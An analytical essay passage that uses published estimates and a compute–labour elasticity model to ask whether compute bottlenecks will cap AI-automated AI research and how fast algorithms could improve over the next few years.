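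Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubled pace to the amount of extra labour it implies. Cotra, who wrote the Biological Anchors report and now works at METR, had not seen the redacted evidence. Her reasoning goes as follows:

1. Capabilities depend on both algorithms and training compute. If compute grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double its pace. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up comes from AI, she uses 2 to 3.
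2. In the Cobb–Douglas form with equal weights, the pace of research is the square root of labour when compute is fixed. So the labour has to grow by the square of 2 to 3, or 4- to 9-fold.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner. After several months of this, the necessary increase is perhaps tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold increase, which is close to her result. But the calculation depends heavily on ρ. If ρ is −0.5, tripling the pace of algorithmic research takes 42 times the labour instead of nine times. If ρ is −1, no amount of labour is enough. So if METR's central estimate and its explanation are right, there is some reason to reject the strongest form of the bottleneck.

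That inference fails if Anthropic also ran far more experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it had every reason to, since faster researchers have more ideas to test. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If labour and compute grow in proportion, labour accounts for 55 per cent of the gain on a log scale, and 55 per cent of METR's 80 per cent is 44 per cent. Tadepalli likewise concludes that AI's own share of the acceleration is below half. He infers the growth in research compute from the company's incentives rather than measuring it. But METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out that growth, and Anthropic's total spending on compute has risen steeply.

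Either way, forecasters had underestimated the pace. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The acceleration was harder to foresee from the index of public models alone, because it is much clearer when Anthropic's internal models are included.

### What a strong or weak bottleneck means for the next few years

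*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, estimates that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. This is the product of yearly gains of 1.5-fold from better hardware, 2.5-fold from investment and 3-fold from algorithms, rounded down. If that rate continues to the end of the decade, effective compute will grow about a thousandfold.

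Automated research mainly changes the factor for algorithms. If progress normally triples efficiency each year, research at m times the normal pace multiplies it by 3^m. This leaves out diminishing returns, so the figures below are upper limits:

| ρ | Highest pace | Yearly gain from algorithms alone | With hardware and investment still growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 9-fold | 34-fold |
| −0.5 | 4 | 81-fold | 300-fold |
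| −0.2 | 32 | over 10^15-fold | – |

Nobody should take the bottom row as a forecast. It means that if ρ is −0.2, something other than compute will limit progress first.

Davidson's 100,000-fold gain in a year requires progress at about 10.5 times today's pace. Progress can go that fast only if ρ is above roughly −0.3, and at −0.2 it takes about 1,000 times today's research labour. If algorithms already improve tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guesses, 5 times today's pace is enough, and the labour required at the same ρ drops to about 55 times today's. Uncertainty about the present rate of progress therefore matters nearly as much as uncertainty about ρ.

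Even with a strong compute bottleneck, automated research would be a big change, but progress would still depend on the supply of chips. Genewein and colleagues mention two frictions that would then matter most. Investment may not keep growing 2.5-fold a year, and more advanced models may need much more compute to run. Automated researchers also run on chips, so a company would have to divide its supply between them and their experiments. If chip supply grew more slowly, developers would have less compute for training and could run fewer experiments to improve their algorithms. This is a limit of cost, so a company could overcome it by building more data centres, but those take years to build.

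If compute is only a weak bottleneck, a shortage of chips would not keep progress slow, and other frictions would determine how far it went. New ideas may become harder to find faster than the number of automated researchers grows. High-quality data may run out, although Genewein and colleagues think models could generate replacements through practice. Some tasks may still need people, which would delay the rest. Epoch AI's Phil Trammell adds that dividing work among millions of virtual researchers and recombining the results may itself limit progress. Genewein and colleagues expect such frictions to eventually slow any explosive growth into an S-curve, but say nobody knows at what point.

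Cotra says that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration implies superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation assumes that neither compute nor any of these frictions will soon become a binding limit. The public evidence is too thin to support that assumption or to justify confidence in a hard ceiling. Over the next year or two, algorithms will probably improve faster than their historical rate, and forecasts should give real weight to both a roughly doubled pace and a much steeper one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* expects that AI could come to design its successors, "given enough compute". Data on each leading company's experimental compute and pace of progress would show how much that condition matters.
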